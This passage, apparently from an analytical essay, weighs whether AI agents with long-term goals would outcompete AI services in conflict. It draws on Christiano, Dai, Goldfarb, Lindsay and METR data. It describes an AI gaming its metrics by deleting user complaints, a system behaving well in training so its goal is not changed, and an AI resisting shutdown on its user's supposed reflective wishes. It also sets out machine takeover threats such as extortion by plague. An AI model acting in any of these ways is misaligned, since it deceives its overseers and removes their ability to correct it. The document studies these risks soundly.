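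Chess supports Barak and Edelman's argument less well. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs could consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer had anything to add. In a conflict whose rules can change, a person might still contribute a view of what a good outcome would now be, which chess players never have to supply because the rules of chess are fixed.

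### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman argue that leadership depends less on raw intelligence than other skilled work does. As evidence, they use cognitive scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, which Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to men's later occupations. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
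|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large firms but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores, about three standard deviations above the average.

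The same figures also give evidence for the opposite view. Heads of larger firms tend to have higher scores, and pay rises with both score and firm size. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, another study based on the Swedish tests, found that chief executives with higher scores tended to run larger companies and earn more, though the effect was not very large.

A group's average score also depends on what else its members needed to get the job. Suppose that the heads of large firms are three standard deviations above average in overall aptitude for the work, and that this aptitude correlates at *r* with the cognitive score. Their average score would then be about 3*r*. An average of 0.85 implies that *r* is about 0.28, so a man who scored one standard deviation higher would on average have 0.28 standard deviations more aptitude, which is a modest effect. Doctors may score higher simply because medical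 schools select students by their marks.

The larger problem is that the sample contains only people. An AI could read every document a company produces and run thousands of copies of itself, and the Swedish conscripts' scores don't measure how much those abilities would help a chief executive. The table is therefore weak evidence about whether AI leaders would beat human ones.

### How services might turn into agents

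Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, called the inference from these scores the weakest point of the essay. He agreed with much of the rest, including the view that AI's comparative advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined decisions. He mainly objected that developers might produce AI systems with long-term goals without wanting to.

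Suppose a firm trains an AI to write software. The firm can judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its choices, or by running it and measuring the results. Running the code is usually the better test, so competing firms will be tempted to rely on results. But an AI rewarded for good measurements can also learn to falsify them, for instance by deleting users' complaints. If the firm discovers this a month later and trains the AI to avoid such tricks, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid only the tricks that the firm would discover within a month. In the second case, it has a reason to care about the month ahead. Christiano gave a 40 per cent chance, which he called a wild guess, that developers who kept to current methods would end up with a significant problem of this kind.

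Christiano also described a shorter route. If a system acquired some long-term goal during training, it would have a reason to behave well until training ended, so that its developers would not change the goal. Its developers could not use good training results to tell it apart from a system that aimed only to do the task. He put the chance that this problem becomes serious soon enough to matter, and that simple fixes fail, at about 25 per cent.

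Edelman answered that a dishonest AI, like a dishonest employee, would do much of its damage to the firm using it, and the firm would have good reason to notice. Edelman added that occasional failures would not be enough to support the hypothesis that only AIs with long-term goals are powerful, because it requires such goals to emerge nearly every time.

Edelman is right about the hypothesis, because people can use powerful services that lack such goals as long as some exist. But Christiano's objection weakens the comparison between the two firms. A government that believes it is using services might be using agents with aims of their own, and could find out at the worst moment. War would make this more likely, since commanders would have little time to read explanations and strong reasons to reward whatever seems to work. In peacetime a defender can at least compare the answers of systems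 that different developers trained separately, though this helps less if the systems have learned the same tricks.

### Copying the other side's strategy

Even if people can build AI systems that serve them faithfully, a rival system that no human controls might have strategies that people cannot use. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considered a world where such a system controls 1 per cent of resources and people control the other 99 per cent. Jessica Taylor had argued that if people divided into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry the groups together should end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

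The argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that any winning strategy open to the opponent must be open to them too. Christiano adds that people need *flexible* influence, which they can decide how to use later, since they do not yet know what they want in the long run. A plan for making money is easy to copy, because people can follow the same steps and keep the profits themselves.

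Christiano had no clean argument for the assumption but thought it was a plausible default, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build a powerful AI that does what they want. In that case, building a very capable AI is a good strategy only for those who share whatever goal it ends up with.

Several of the other failures are about conflict. People depend on food crops and ecosystems, so a machine could threaten them with a plague that would not harm the machine. An opponent can attack an AI by manipulating the person it serves, since the AI's instructions will change when that person's wishes do. A player that doesn't mind if the world is destroyed can take risks that others cannot copy. A group with 1 per cent of the power might threaten to destroy everything unless it received half, a threat that the majority cannot make in return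 because it has too much to lose.

These threats work like rocking the boat in Schelling's example, where whoever minds the disaster least has the advantage. That could be a machine whose goal doesn't require living people, but it could also be a human fanatic without AI. An AI with an open-ended goal would gain no such advantage if it needed the planet intact. The danger therefore comes from what a side values and depends on, whether or not its goal is open-ended.

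One reader objected that some strategies are useful only to whoever moves first. In a duel, the slower cowboy gains nothing by copying the plan "shoot first" after the other has fired. Another reader replied that the assumption is about which strategies are available from the start, and does not require anyone to imitate moves they have just seen. This defence works for a side that has prepared as early as its opponent, but not for a side that does not know it has an opponent.

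Wei Dai made a more basic objection in the comments on Christiano's post. Christiano's proposed AI systems would respect their users' short-term preferences, including the wish to stay in control of the system and to correct it, which is called *corrigibility*. But users make mistakes, such as overlooking strategies too subtle for them to understand, so an AI that defers to them will do worse in the long run than a rival that defers to nobody. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. A human player may realise that the program is getting into better positions but be unable to stop it, except by handing every move to another program that plays to win.

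Christiano answered that a short-term preference could be much broader than an order to start a car company. It could be an instruction to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The AI would then seek influence by the same methods as the rival AI, and the user would decide what to use it for. Dai thought Christiano was using "short-term preference" too loosely, because he seemed to mean narrow preferences when arguing that such an AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it could compete.

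Christiano replied that he meant preferences "on reflection", roughly what a person would want after thinking carefully. Dai saw a problem with this too, since an AI might conclude that its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running, and so resist when the actual user tried to switch it off. Christiano accepted that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a precaution, even where they would not prefer it on reflection. Nobody settled the matter, and another participant, Issa Rice, counted six senses in which a preference can be short or long.

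The part of this exchange that matters for step four is the instruction "acquire flexible influence". It has no end point, so a side that uses it to match an unrestrained rival gives its AI something very close to an open-ended goal. The side keeps the right to decide what the influence is for, and can add an expiry date, a budget and a list of forbidden means. Dai's objection implies that each of these limits puts the side at a disadvantage against a rival without them, but nobody has measured how large the disadvantage is. The chess example probably exaggerates it, because the owner of a chess program has nothing useful to tell it after "win", while a government whose opponent has just cut off a vital mineral may have a lot to tell its AI about what it now wants.

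### Judgment, and how long agents can work

Strategic studies has a similar disagreement. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment here means working out what matters and how much, which in game theory would be setting the payoffs. AI makes prediction cheaper, and when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap printers increase the demand for paper. They conclude that AI will make people more important in war.

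Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do best where data are good and judgments are clear, as in much of logistics and administration. Commanders in a fluid conflict usually have neither. Because AI makes data and judgment more valuable, adversaries will attack them by feeding false information to the other side's systems or creating situations in which that side's aims conflict. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore foresee friction and controversy rather than rapid wars between robots. They accept the premise that war's rules are contestable but reach nearly the opposite conclusion from step four.

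Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen go further in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. They argue that command depends on *abduction*, inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. A commander who sees an enemy column turn north at night with its headlights on has to consider whether the enemy wants to be seen. Machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, and Hunter and Bowen hold that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. They apply this argument to both tactical and strategic command, so they also disagree with Drexler about which decisions AI should take over.

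This account of AI was more persuasive when systems mostly classified images and predicted the next move in a game. It is hard to describe what the best models do in ARC-AGI-3 as anything but inferring an explanation, although no enemy there wants them to infer the wrong rule. But the model that always had France invade Russia in 1812 made exactly the mistake that Hunter and Bowen describe.

Agents can now work alone for much longer, too. In March 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported that the best public models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 50 minutes, and that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the length would have reached nearly seven hours by December 2026. Progress has been somewhat faster, and leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day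 or more. In 2022, Barak and Edelman expected reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, to struggle with long tasks. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a system completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers have got further with reinforcement learning than this calculation suggests.

However, a software task has an end, and usually has tests that show whether the agent succeeded, so it is short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense even if it takes a week. Agents that can complete longer tasks therefore strengthen the people who use AI services along with everyone else. If agents can soon handle bounded tasks that last for months, a campaign like Germany's in 1917 would fit inside a single task. No comparable measurement exists for strategies that take years to succeed and face opponents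 who are trying to ruin them, so the long-task figures do little to settle the dispute about foresight.

They bear more directly on Goldfarb and Lindsay, who wrote when an AI system typically made one prediction at a time. An agent that works for a day makes many small judgments, such as whether a slow but reliable method is good enough. Models can also propose aims and argue for them. If judgment means seeing what an existing aim requires in a new situation, models can now exercise it too, and further tests could show how much better or worse than people they are at it.

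Judgment can also mean the authority to choose the aim, and passing a test of ability doesn't give an AI that authority. Suppose a government tells its AI to keep a strait open, and the AI finds that the surest way is to let the enemy have an island where 3,000 of the country's citizens live. A human commander would have to ask whether the government accepts losing the island. An AI with its own standing goal could give up the island at once and keep the strait open, but whether its side had won would depend on what the government and the islanders had wanted from the conflict.
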